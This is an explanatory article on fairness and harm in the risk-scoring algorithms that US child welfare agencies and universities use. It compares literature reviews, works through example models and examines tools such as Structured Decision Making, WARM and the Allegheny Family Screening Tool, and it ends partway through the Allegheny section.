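# Fairness and harm in risk-scoring algorithms used by child welfare agencies and universities

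## How agencies and universities score people for risk

A risk score is a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of a specific bad outcome. Child welfare agencies in the United States, which respond to suspected abuse and neglect of children, use risk scores to help decide which families to investigate and what care a child should get. Universities use them to identify students who may fail a course or drop out. Some scores come from simple questionnaires that assign points to answers, while others come from statistical models that use hundreds of facts about each person. Supporters hope the scores will make decisions quicker and more consistent, but critics fear they will repeat old biases and put families and students under closer watch.

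Two literature reviews examine how people build these programs. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms...* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) covers 50 papers and agency reports on child welfare in the United States. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh, 2023) covers 62 papers on universities. Both found that designers relied mostly on easily recorded data, with little input from the people affected. Shion Guha co-wrote both reviews, which helps explain why they use the same criteria.

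### The path of a child welfare case

Procedures vary by state, but most follow the outline in *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020), a factsheet from the federal Children's Bureau. A case begins with a report of suspected maltreatment, usually from someone required by state law to report it, such as a teacher or doctor. A worker then decides whether the agency will investigate, a step known as screening. The worker screens the report out if it contains too little information or describes nothing that meets the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. Agencies received 4.365 million such referrals in federal fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026).

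Within hours or days of accepting a report, the agency sends a caseworker, who talks to the parents and often to the child, teachers or doctors. The caseworker then decides whether the evidence substantiates the allegation. Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026) reports that 16% of investigated children were found to be victims. If the caseworker sees a continuing risk, the agency may offer the family services at home. If the danger is serious, the agency can ask a court to remove the child. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2026) reports that about 175,000 children entered foster care in fiscal 2025. Neglect was a factor in 55% of those entries and physical abuse in 13%.

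A court must hold a hearing on a child's permanent home within 12 months of the child's removal. A 1997 federal law also requires the state to move to end the parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in care. Agencies may therefore plan for a return home and for adoption at the same time. The Congressional Research Service reports that of the children who left care in fiscal 2025, 52% went back to a parent or to live informally with a relative, 36% left through adoption or legal guardianship, and 9% grew too old for the system.

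Agencies can use scores at nearly every one of these points. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, studied a Wisconsin agency for two years and mapped the tools used in its cases. At the state's hotline, a risk assessment algorithm helps staff decide which calls to investigate. After a child is removed from home, a tool called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths) converts 104 ratings into a recommended level of foster care, from 1 to 5, and the amount the state pays the foster parents. Other tools track progress towards a permanent home and estimate a foster child's risk of sex trafficking and the chance that a closed case will come back. Agency staff can only recommend whether a child goes home or to adoptive parents, and a judge decides.

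Federal officials would like child welfare agencies to use algorithms more. The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) lists existing and possible uses, including checking open investigations, assigning staff to cases by risk, and matching children with caregivers.

### The path of a student

Universities start scoring students before they arrive. *From Early Alerts to Enrollment Strategy*, an article in the trade magazine Insight Into Academia, describes models that forecast enrolment from past admissions results, geography, responsiveness to financial aid and contact with the university. Other tools test simulated aid offers against tuition revenue targets. At this stage the "bad outcome" may be bad only for the university, such as an admitted applicant going elsewhere. Some of the algorithms in the research literature concern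 admission decisions.

After enrolment, the scores concern academic progress. McConvey and colleagues sorted the papers they reviewed by target outcome, and several categories cover this stage: course recommendations, grade prediction, engagement with a course, and retention (whether a student stays enrolled). During the term, the usual product is an early alert, a flag that a student may fail or leave, meant to prompt help. According to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*, early alert systems combine course grades, financial records and advising notes with data from the learning management system, the website where students find course material and hand in work, which logs their clicks. In 2020 EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, reported that 19% of students had received an alert or nudge about their academic performance within the past year. Low marks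 on tests and quizzes were a common trigger. Data on students who leave before graduating is used to build the next model.

### From old records to a flag

A hypothetical county wants to estimate, when it receives a report about a child, how likely a court is to place that child in foster care within two years. Its analysts collect several thousand reports that are at least two years old. For each report, they record three predictors, the pieces of information that the model will use as input: how many earlier reports the agency had received about the family, whether the youngest child was under three, and whether a parent had a record of drug treatment. They also record the target outcome, the recorded event that the model will predict. In this example, the target outcome is foster placement within two years, entered as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not.

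Next the analysts fit a model. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression, which has two steps:

z = b₀ + b₁ × (earlier reports) + b₂ × (child under three) + b₃ × (drug treatment record)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first line multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds the results. The second converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which the county reads as a probability. The analysts fit the model by choosing the weights that make the outcomes in the old records most probable. They would normally set some records aside and test the model on those, because a model tends to perform better on the data used to fit it.

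Suppose fitting the model gives a starting value of −4.0 and weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. Two families then come to the county's attention on the same day.

| | Weight | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Earlier reports | 0.5 each | 3 reports: +1.5 | 1 report: +0.5 |
| Youngest child under three | 0.8 | yes: +0.8 | yes: +0.8 |
| Parent's drug treatment record | 1.1 | yes: +1.1 | yes: +1.1 |
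| Total (z) | | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Estimated probability (p) | | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Flag at a threshold of 0.30 | | yes | no |

The families differ only by two earlier reports, which double the estimate. In this model, each further report multiplies the odds of placement (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by about 1.65, whether or not an investigator substantiated the report.

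The last row depends on where people set the threshold, the score above which the county flags a family. The county may have chosen 0.30 because it has enough investigators to handle the number of families flagged at that threshold. It would flag both families at 0.15 and neither at 0.40.

Real models are larger, and the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, drew on 800 pieces of administrative data. Call screeners there see a rank from 1 to 20 or a high- or low-risk label instead of a probability. The older manual tools also produce a score, but a caseworker answers a fixed list of questions whose weights somebody set beforehand, often elsewhere. That difference matters for cost and accuracy, but less for many questions of fairness, since either kind of tool can count the wrong things.

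### Errors, proxies and what the records leave out

If the estimate is accurate, courts will place children from about 35 of every hundred families with Family A's score. The county flags all hundred, so about 65 are false positives, people flagged who would not have had the bad outcome. Among a hundred families like Family B, about 17 are false negatives, people who were not flagged but did have the bad outcome. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Where to set it depends on how much harm each error does, which differs greatly between child welfare agencies and universities. A false positive at a hotline can send an investigator to a family's home, while one at a university may mean an unnecessary email from an adviser.

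The county's model does not use race, which is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which law or policy forbids discrimination. Other protected attributes include sex, age, disability and citizenship. Leaving race out does not remove its influence, because other predictors carry some information about it. The number of earlier reports is one example, since Child Trends notes that Black and Indigenous families are over-represented from the reporting stage onwards. Such a predictor is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. Target outcomes can also be proxies. The county is concerned about harm to children, but it trained its model to predict a court's decision to remove them, which is easier to look up.

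All three predictors in the example are case risk factors, which are recorded facts that the agency treats as signs of danger. Even the drug treatment record raises the family's score, though it may show a parent getting help. Such a system is deficit-based, meaning that it uses negative facts about people to predict a negative outcome. A strength-based system would record abilities, supports and goals, such as a grandmother who can take the children at weekends, or it would predict a good outcome, such as a safe return home. Saxena and colleagues cite workshops in which families, child welfare workers and service providers objected to the deficit-based frameworks they saw in such systems. A deficit-based model for students would count failed courses and missed logins but have no field for a study group or a clear career plan.

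### Baumer's three strategies

Both reviews judge algorithms against human-centered algorithm design, a framework of three strategies proposed by Eric Baumer, a researcher in human-computer interaction. McConvey and colleagues want such a framework because performance figures measure how well an algorithm functions, which may not match what the people concerned would call success.

Theoretical design uses theories from the behavioural and social sciences to choose the predictors and interpret the results. The invented county used no such theories and took its predictors from the columns already in its database. A theoretical approach would have started with research on why children come to harm and what protects them.

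In participatory design, the people a system will affect and the people who will use it help design it. For the county, they are parents, foster youth and call screeners, and for a university, they are students and advisers.

In speculative design, designers imagine what could follow from a risk-scoring system, including from the assumptions in its "ground truth", the recorded outcomes taken as fact in the model. For example, they might consider whether parents would avoid drug treatment after learning that it raises their score, which no test on old records can show.

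In applying the framework, McConvey and colleagues checked every paper for all three strategies, while Saxena and colleagues framed their questions mainly around the theoretical one. McConvey and colleagues looked, for instance, at whether educational theory had led or matched the design, and whether students, faculty or counsellors had a meaningful role in choosing data or evaluating the model. Both reviews assess the design process. Since a model could satisfy all three strategies and still misjudge people, or ignore them and predict well, a poor result in the reviews is a reason to look for harm but does not by itself prove any.

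### Why institutions adopt scores, and how many have

Child welfare agencies are short of money and staff. Saxena and Guha describe case managers with about 20 cases each, most of whom quit within two years. Agencies also face public anger when they remove a child wrongly and when they fail to remove one who then dies, and a score gives them a decision they can defend. The other common argument for scoring is consistency. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that before it had a model, its screeners sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones. That comparison assumes that the risk ranking is right. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America, a coalition of agencies, said in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) that the tools can be useful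 but will not fix every cause of poor decisions in a field with a workforce crisis.

University leaders also worry about money, and a student who drops out stops paying tuition. McConvey and colleagues point to falling government support, rising fees and a growing emphasis on performance metrics. High advising caseloads make automatic alerts more appealing. Tyton Partners' *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025), which presents a survey across more than 825 US institutions, includes these caseloads among the struggles it covers.

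Most child welfare agencies score risk in some way, though mostly by hand. About two thirds of states use Structured Decision Making, a set of manual tools, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, and most of the others have their own checklists. Models fitted to local records are much rarer, and counts of them differ. The ACLU's 2021 survey, *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, found predictive tools in use in at least 11 states. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reported that only four of the states represented at a federal meeting in December 2025 had counties with such models. The meeting drew 21 agencies, so four is a minimum. One of the four was Oregon, which Saxena and Guha list among the places that had shut down their programs by 2022.

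The number of agencies using these tools is likely to grow. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the federal health department to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI, in particular to recruit foster carers and match them with children (Federal Register, 2025). The department has since awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions, including Texas, Ohio and New Jersey, for three-year pilots due to start on September 30, 2026. Some pilots will sort hotline calls and others will help with placements or paperwork, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. States can also claim back half of certain costs.

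Figures for universities are vaguer because surveys tend to ask about AI in general rather than risk scores. The software vendor Ellucian found that institution-wide use of AI rose from 49% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Use by the staff who meet students looks much lower. In a survey by Tyton Partners (2025), only 3% of frontline staff used the AI features in their advising software, and those who didn't often distrusted the features or had no training. A university may well have an early alert system that few of its advisers use.

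## What the two literature reviews found

Adoption surveys count the institutions that score people but rarely cover what goes into the scores. The widest evidence on these inputs comes from Saxena and colleagues on child welfare and McConvey and colleagues on universities. Both teams read published papers and recorded each model's predictors, statistical method and target outcome. In both fields, they found models that include detailed information about the family or student but very little about the institution. Some of their other conclusions are harder to reconcile with their own tables.

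### How the reviewers chose and coded papers

Saxena and colleagues searched five digital libraries, two in computing and three run by large academic publishers. They looked for papers that combined a term for the field, such as "foster care", with one for the technique, such as "regression" or "neural network". They set no limit on dates and followed the citations in the papers they found. To qualify, a publication had to be peer-reviewed or come from a government agency, and it had to discuss its methods, predictors and outcomes in technical terms. Fifty publications on the US system met these criteria: 40 articles from social science venues, three computer science papers and seven agency reports.

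The reviewers defined algorithms broadly enough to include manually scored checklists, such as Structured Decision Making, as well as statistical models and machine learning. Most of the algorithms used more than a hundred predictors, which the reviewers grouped under 16 codes such as "traumatic experiences" and "child strengths". They also labeled each publication with one method and one target outcome.

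McConvey and colleagues searched only the ACM Digital Library, a collection of computing research, in July 2022. Their search for phrases such as "learning analytics" and "higher education" with "machine learning" returned 4,418 papers. They looked for peer-reviewed work from 2010 onwards that explained its model and used data on students at universities or colleges, or in the open online courses these institutions run. They kept 62 papers, 59 of them from conferences. They could assign each paper several kinds of input and method but only one target outcome.

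In both projects the first author did the coding. Saxena's co-authors helped to settle ambiguous codes.

### What goes into child welfare models

The most common predictors in the 50 publications concern harm and danger. Thirty publications (60%) used the child's traumatic experiences as a predictor, a category that covers neglect, physical or sexual abuse, and violence in the family or community. Twenty-six (52%) used the birth parents' risks and needs, such as poor mental health, drug use or unstable housing, and the same number used the child's emotional and behavioural needs. Twenty (40%) used the child's demographics. Only 11 (22%) used any of the child's strengths, such as coping skills or optimism.

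Even fewer publications used data about the agency or its staff. Two (4%) included agency traits, such as location or staff vacancies, and one (2%) included caseworker traits, such as caseload and training. This surprised the reviewers, because earlier research links caseworker turnover to children moving between placements. They cite a San Diego County study that attributed 70% of placement moves to the system or its policies. Without data on the agency and its caseworkers, a model can only link outcomes to the people in the case. If children in one district keep moving because their caseworkers quit, the model may give weight to whatever those children have in common.

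Twenty-eight of the publications (56%) predicted future maltreatment, and 15 recommended a type of placement, such as a foster home or residential treatment. Five studied what successful placements have in common, and two matched children with foster parents. Saxena and colleagues also cross-tabulated predictors with outcomes, and the figures for the two largest groups are below.

| Predictor used | Risk models (28) | Placement models (15) |
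|---|---|---|
| Child's traumatic experiences | 15 (54%) | 10 (67%) |
| Parents' risks and needs | 15 (54%) | 8 (53%) |
| Child's emotional and behavioural needs | 7 (25%) | 13 (87%) |
| Child's risk behaviours | 7 (25%) | 12 (80%) |
| Child's strengths | 3 (11%) | 5 (33%) |
| Agency or caseworker traits | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers consider placement models generally more equitable than risk models because they weigh a child's talents, interests and school achievements against the problems. Placement models may include these strengths simply because they use more facts of nearly every kind about the child, including the bad ones. In the table, 12 of the 15 placement models count risk behaviours such as self-harm, compared with 7 of the 28 risk models. Agencies use placement models later in a case, when a caseworker has had time to assess the child more fully.

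The difference in strengths also depends on a handful of papers, some of which describe versions of the same tool. Six of the 50 publications discuss the CANS foster care tool, and seven discuss Structured Decision Making. Several states have adapted these tools, and the reviewers counted each version separately. About a quarter of the sample may therefore come from two families of tools.

Only 2 of the 28 risk models were counted as using the child's earlier involvement with child welfare. That looks too low, because an agency can easily look this up. The reviewers may have coded earlier findings of abuse as traumatic experiences instead. They grouped so many predictors into 16 codes that the counts depend heavily on such choices.

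Saxena and colleagues trace much of this pattern to the data that agencies had. In 1995 the federal government began funding state case management databases. Afterwards the number of papers using regression rose sharply, and more of them used children's strengths, needs and risks, which the databases recorded. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but risk assessment was also growing more popular in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the change came from the new data. The reviewers found only one algorithm that researchers had built from child welfare theory, and four more papers that proposed one.

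They also object to regression itself because it tends to fit typical cases best, and the most severe abuse is rare and atypical. A model could therefore predict well on average but badly for the children in most danger. The review includes no test of the 50 models on severe cases, so this objection is only a reason to check a model for the problem.

### What goes into university models

University models most often use grades, which appeared in 32 of the 62 papers (52%). Twenty-eight papers used demographic data, and 27 (44%) used at least one protected attribute. Eighteen used activity in the learning management system, such as clicks, logins and time spent on videos, and 18 used enrolment records such as course load. Only six used surveys, in which students could report things like their interests, prior knowledge or mental health.

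As in child welfare, the university papers rarely used data about the institution. Three papers (5%) used facts about the university or course, such as its overall retention rate, and all three were about institutional planning. None of the models that scored students included such facts. If students click less because a course website is badly designed, the missing clicks will still count against them. None of the 18 papers that used data on this online activity questioned whether it measures engagement.

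The most common target outcomes were retention (19 papers) and grades (18). The others were advice on courses and programmes (7), institutional planning (5), engagement (4), student services such as chatbots (4), automatic marking (3) and admissions (2). Fifteen of the 19 retention models and 10 of the 18 grade models used demographic data, but only 3 of the other 25 papers did. Universities are therefore most likely to consider students' backgrounds when predicting whether they will fail or leave.

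McConvey and colleagues also report that, over time, models began to make decisions about students, researchers turned to deep learning, and the use of protected attributes grew significantly. Grouping their yearly counts into before 2018 and from 2018 onward gives mixed results.

| | 2012–2017 (19 papers) | 2018–July 2022 (43 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts grades or retention | 16 (84%) | 21 (49%) |
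| Uses deep learning | 0 | 14 (33%) |
| Uses gender | 9 (47%) | 14 (33%) |
| Uses age | 7 (37%) | 11 (26%) |
| Uses ethnicity | 3 (16%) | 7 (16%) |

The papers' dates support the change in purpose. All seven papers on course and programme advice and both papers on admissions date from 2018 or later. The reviewers worry about these uses because an admissions model can keep someone out, while a retention model can at worst send a student to useless help. In one paper they describe, the researchers predicted which applicants would stay and find a job, and used the prediction to decide whom to admit to a master's programme.

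Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, appeared suddenly in 2018, but its share of papers did not keep growing. It was used in 4 of 9 papers in 2019 and in 3 of 11 in both 2020 and 2021. Other forms of machine learning were more common in each of those years. The reviewers' main concern is that people cannot easily see how a deep model reaches a result. Only four of the papers using deep learning or language processing discussed this problem, and only one of those four considered what its results might mean.

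More papers used gender and ethnicity after 2017 because there were more papers. As a share of the total, the use of gender and age fell and the use of ethnicity stayed the same, so the figures do not support the claim that researchers increasingly build models with protected attributes. The 44% share for the whole period is still high enough to matter.

### The two fields side by side

| | Child welfare review (2020) | Higher education review (2023) |
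|---|---|---|
| Sample | 50 publications, US only, any date | 62 papers, any country, 2012–2022 |
| Where the reviewers searched | Five digital libraries | One digital library |
| Most common predictors | Child's trauma (60%), parents' risks and needs (52%), child's emotional and behavioural needs (52%) | Grades (52%), demographics (45%) |
| Facts about the institution | Agency 4%, caseworker 2% | 5% |
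| Most common target outcomes | Future maltreatment (56%) | Retention (31%), grades (29%) |
| Main methods | Classical statistics (68%) | Machine learning (77%) |
| Built on theory | 1, plus 4 proposals | 2 |
| Worked with the people affected or the staff | 1, mentioned in passing | 3 |

The difference in methods comes partly from how the reviews label them. Saxena and colleagues put regression under classical statistics, while McConvey and colleagues list logistic regression under both statistics and machine learning, so the reviews could have put very similar models in different categories.

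The figures for participation are also hard to compare, partly because only the university review includes a systematic check for it. Its three examples range from a study of users' needs to a project in which academic advisers took part in the research. The only child welfare example is a series of workshops on people's views of algorithms, so it did not involve anyone in building a model.

### A disagreement over demographics

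The two reviews take opposing views on including race and similar characteristics in models. Saxena and colleagues are surprised that more than half of the child welfare models left out demographics, given the well-known racial disparities in the system. McConvey and colleagues criticise university models for including them. They object that most papers treated the link between a student's gender or ethnicity and academic success as a fact, and they cite Yu and colleagues, who found that protected attributes did not improve dropout prediction. The reviews share an author, so a simple difference of outlook is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

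Some of the conflict comes from the reviews' codes. In the child welfare review, "Demographics" is broad enough to include a model that doesn't use race. In the university review, age is a protected attribute, so the invented county's question about a child under three would count as one, though few people would object to a hotline model that uses a baby's age.

More importantly, the codes in both reviews cover only predictors. Analysts can also keep race out of the model and use it afterwards to compare errors between groups, but a team that did this would be coded the same as a team that never considered race. It is reasonable for the child welfare reviewers to want disparities examined and for the university reviewers to want proof that a sensitive predictor is needed. An agency could meet both demands by recording race for checks and requiring a justification before using it in the score.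 Neither review includes that rule, and we cannot tell from their counts how many teams already follow it.

### What counting papers can show

Both reviews show which kinds of facts researchers put into published models. They argue that some of these facts cause harm, but they did not measure it. The number of models that use a predictor also doesn't show how much that predictor matters, because a model is counted the same way whether trauma barely changes the score or decides it. The direction of the effect can differ too, since a history of trauma might lead to an investigation under one model and a better-supported foster home under another.

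Measuring a model's unfairness requires its results for different groups of people, and a list of its predictors is not enough. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a 2025 paper on the risks of language models in education, describes a test that compared such results for three risk prediction models. All three showed notable bias across gender, parents' education, first language and home literacy environment.

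A published model may also never have been used to score anyone. Of the 50 child welfare publications, 27 discussed real systems and 23 proposed new ones. McConvey and colleagues found no research showing that universities were using dropout models effectively. Many of the tools that institutions do use never appear in the academic literature. According to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on vendor-supplied early warning systems, most universities do not build their own. Both review teams acknowledge that they may have missed unpublished and proprietary systems.

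The choice of libraries to search also affects the results. Computing conferences tend to publish new techniques, and researchers who start from a theory of learning may well publish in education journals instead. The figure of 2 theory-based papers out of 62 could therefore be too low for university research as a whole. The child welfare finding is stronger on this point because four fifths of that sample came from social science venues, where theory should be easiest to find, and the reviewers still found only one algorithm based on theory.

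Both reviews contain small errors:

- The child welfare abstract describes all 50 publications as peer-reviewed, though seven were reports. The rules admitted reports by government agencies, but the reviewers describe these seven as coming from non-profit organisations.
- The child welfare reviewers give two papers out of 50 as 8% at one point.
- The university reviewers give their total as 62 papers in most places and 63 in the conclusion.
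- A column of yearly paper totals in the university review actually adds up demographic features. It gives 20 for 2020, when the sample had 11 papers.
- The university text gives 48 machine learning papers and the tables give 41, probably because the tables list deep learning separately.
- One university paper that involved academic advisers appears under course advice in the text and under retention in a table.

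None of these changes the main pattern, but they are a reason not to lean on differences of one or two papers.

### What the reviewers recommend

Saxena and colleagues want designers to start from research on what helps children, and to involve caseworkers and families from design through evaluation. They would add predictors that are harder to quantify, including conditions inside the agency. They would aim to improve foster children's lives as well as lower risk, for example by matching children with suitable foster parents.

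McConvey and colleagues ask for theory and participation too, but they put more weight on what happens after a prediction. They want researchers to plan help for students along with the model, and to judge the model by whether more students stay enrolled. Only one paper they found examined the effect of such help, and it reported no effect on retention. They also want universities to set rules for models that make decisions about students.

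These recommendations are sensible responses to the gaps, but the reviews contain almost no evidence that following them produces fairer or more useful scores. Neither sample had many theory-based or participatory models to compare with the rest. An agency that adopted the recommendations would be experimenting and should measure the results.

One suggestion from the child welfare reviewers was to analyse caseworkers' written notes, which hold details that checklists miss. Moon, Tamura and colleagues, including Saxena and Guha, have since tested language models on notes from a large Canadian agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026). The tools showed potential for tracking families' progress towards set goals, but they missed the developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, which were the cases where staff most wanted help.

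### What later reviews add

Hall, Sage and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare*, set out partly to fill gaps left by the 2020 review. They object that it mixed machine learning with scored checklists and included a chatbot for foster youth, and they note that it left out how well each model performed and what data its designers had used. They applied much stricter criteria, accepting only machine learning models that researchers had tested and recommended for use in decisions, which left 15 studies published between 2010 and 2020. Nine came from the United States, four from New Zealand, and one each from the Netherlands and Japan.

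The narrower sample has a similar focus, with 10 of the 15 studies predicting maltreatment. Hall and colleagues also checked what each team had done about ethics, equity and bias. Six teams had considered at least one of these when designing or introducing the model, and three had evaluated the model for them. Two teams did both, so eight of the 15 did neither. Two studies used protective factors, which make maltreatment less likely.

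Participation looks far more common here, at 6 of 15 studies, in large part because the definition was generous. A study qualified if someone from an agency that might use the data had co-written it, and four of the six qualified this way. In a fifth, the researchers explained the model to the health workers who would use it. Only one team reported meeting community members who had been through the child welfare system.

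Hall and colleagues rated the performance of 13 models and found seven good or excellent. Ratings tended to be higher where researchers had more data or had tried more algorithms. Some ratings may be too high, because one team tested its model on the data used to build it and four did not report how they tested theirs. The reviewers also warn against treating performance as fairness, since a model trained on biased decisions can predict those decisions very accurately.

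Three years later, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) made similar complaints after a wider search. In *Beware the algorithm*, they screened 5,393 records on children's social care and kept 37 studies. Most of the models lacked transparency, and the studies gave little information on how researchers had developed them or how often they were wrong. Few studies examined bias or what happens to families after a false positive. In many studies, the researchers nonetheless expected the tools to spread quickly by linking more sets of records.

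García-García, Gómez-Núñez and Molla-Esparza (2026), in *Applications of learning analytics in the study of academic performance*, examined systematic reviews of university research published up to May 2025 and found notable shortcomings in both their content and their methods. *Imbalanced Multi-class Prediction of Student Drop-out and Graduation* (2026) covers 70 articles from 2017 to 2025 and shows that their results are hard to combine because researchers chose different target outcomes, measures of success and ways of testing. They also differed in how they handled the shortage of dropouts in their data. That shortage can make a poor model look good. If ten students in a hundred leave, a model that predicts everyone will stay is 90% accurate but never identifies a student who needs help.

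## Family case records as predictors

The reviews' counts show how many models use a child's trauma or a parent's drug problem, but not how such a fact raises a family's score. Someone must first record the fact, and someone else decides how much weight to give it and whether it ever stops counting. Checklists and statistical models handle these steps differently, but either can treat a visit to a therapist or an argument with a caseworker as a sign of danger.

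### Adding up a checklist

Structured Decision Making, a set of manual tools that most states use, turns a family's history into points. After investigating a report, the caseworker fills in a family risk assessment with two short lists of questions, one about neglect and one about abuse. The questions include earlier investigations, the number of children, the age of the youngest, and a parent's drug use or mental health. Each answer has a fixed number of points. The caseworker adds up each list, looks up the risk level for each total, and gives the family the higher level.

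Suppose a neglect checklist gives 2 points for three or more earlier investigations, 1 for a child under two, 1 for a parent's mental health problem and 1 for having four or more children. Five points count as high risk. A family with three children and every other factor on the list scores 4, and the birth of a fourth child moves it to high risk even if the parents' care hasn't changed. Some facts, such as a severe injury to a very young child, override the total, and a caseworker can raise a risk level that looks too low.

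Designers pick items like these because families with those features reappeared more often in past agency records. An item can therefore add points to a family's risk score even if the feature it records does not cause harm. Structured Decision Making assesses immediate danger separately, because how badly a child is hurt today is a different question from whether another report will follow.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which has an interest in defending its own statistical model, lists several weaknesses of manual tools. They have to be short, they often ask for subjective judgements, workers make mistakes filling them in, and almost none have been tested on local families. The county also cites a 2022 research review that found very little evidence for most of them.

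The best evidence for statistical models comes from a comparison in California. Researchers compared the 7% of children whom a model ranked highest with a group of the same size that the Structured Decision Making checklist rated as very high risk. Of the model's group, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of the checklist's group. The model's group also had more substantiated allegations (33.0% against 12.8%) and was more likely to have three further referrals (29.5% against 12.7%). The lead researcher, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, also helped to develop Allegheny County's model, so the comparison was not neutral, but the gaps are large. The California model used only child protection records, which suggests that a model can outperform a checklist without data on a family's health, benefits or time in jail.

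### Cooperation as a risk factor in Washington

Some checklist items depend heavily on how a caseworker sees a parent. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena et al.) examines this problem in the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a checklist that more than 30 states have adopted. Developers have reused WARM's items in newer algorithms.

The study used 2,000 cases from Washington State. Earlier researchers had converted the caseworkers' written notes into numerical codes. They coded physical abuse, for example, from 1 (no marks) to 6 (permanent disability or death). Saxena's team compared these codes with the WARM ratings, which run from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk), and found that the two often differed for the same family.

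| Item | Notes described a risk but WARM had "no risk" | Notes described no risk but WARM had moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic stress | 27.2% | not given |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Caregiver does not recognise the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

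Each percentage is a share of the cases in which the notes did, or did not, describe that risk. Caseworkers often left money and housing problems off the forms even when they had described them in the notes. These figures don't show which source was right, since the same caseworker produced both. A caseworker might record sexual abuse on the form and then explain in the notes that the other parent had acted to protect the child.

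The researchers also fitted a regression model to see which WARM items best predicted the overall risk rating. The parent's cooperation with the agency had the largest positive weight. Each one-point worsening in the cooperation rating multiplied the odds of a higher-risk classification by about 1.52, so moving from 0 to 5 would multiply them by about eight if nothing else changed. The caregiver's stress and nurturance also helped predict the overall rating. Parents whom caseworkers rated as uncooperative also tended to get poor ratings for parenting skills and for protecting the child.

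The cooperation item measures how a parent responds to the agency's help, but not the quality of that help. A mother who misses a parenting class because she works nights may look uncooperative, and so may a father whose caseworker never returns his calls. Refusing help can be a warning sign, and the study cites research linking family engagement to whether abuse happens again. But a caseworker's skill also affects engagement, and WARM rates only the parent.

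The model predicted the caseworker's overall rating, and the same caseworker had also rated the parent's cooperation. It therefore shows how caseworkers form a judgement, not what makes abuse recur. The cooperation item comes from a set of scales published in 1987. It is still unknown whether several other items on those scales, such as a parent's motivation or recognition of problems, are linked to recurrence.

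The severity of abuse may be no better a predictor. The final model included the frequency of abuse or neglect among its 12 terms but had no general measure of severity. This is consistent with severity adding little, but it doesn't show whether severe abuse is more likely to recur, because the model did not predict recurrence. The model also gave "deviant arousal" a negative weight in one entry and a positive weight in another, so the model's weights are a poor guide to causes.

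### Inside Allegheny County's tool

A statistical model can avoid some subjective ratings by taking its predictors from government databases. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, around Pittsburgh, introduced in August 2016. It scores reports of possible neglect when they reach the county's hotline. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool does not determine whether those are investigated. Before August 2016, the county had no formal assessment tool, and screeners had to search family records themselves.

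The developers started with nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014. The 800 possible predictors came from several kinds of record:

- earlier referrals and other child welfare history
- county jail and juvenile probation
- mental health and drug treatment, which the county calls behavioural health
- public benefits, such as Medicaid and disability payments
- birth records and demographics

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of public participation in government AI, reports that presenters at the county's community meetings told residents the tool would use only data the county already collected and owned. That may reassure people who fear new data collection, but critics object to the reuse of existing records. The county now uses records created to pay for someone's treatment to help decide whether to investigate them.

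The first version estimated both the chance of another referral and the chance that a court would remove the child within two years. Later versions kept only removal, a stand-in for harm with problems of its own. The developers also changed how they chose predictors. For the first version they set a cut-off that they described in a footnote as "rather arbitrary". For the second they used LASSO, a form of logistic regression that charges a price for every weight. It looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

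misfit to past outcomes + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + |b₃| + …)

The first part is small when the model's estimates match the outcomes in the old records. The second part grows with the size of the weights, so a predictor that adds little gets a weight of zero, which removes it from the model. Raising λ removes more predictors. The developers picked the largest λ that kept performance within one standard error of the best result, which gave them a simpler model. When two predictors carry nearly the same information, LASSO may keep one and drop the other, so the fact that a predictor was kept does not prove that it matters on its own.

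They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to a randomly chosen child who was not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

The tool then converts each child's estimated probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the test records from 2010 to 2014, so a 20 means that the estimate would have been in the top 5% of that group. Fewer than half of the children who score 20 are removed, so the top score does not mean that removal is likely. Screeners see a result based on the highest score in the household and the children's ages, not the score for each child.

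| What the screener sees | When it appears | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | A score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | Investigate |
| Low-risk label | All scores 12 or less, and all children at least 7 | Do not investigate |
| Highest score in the household | All other cases | None |

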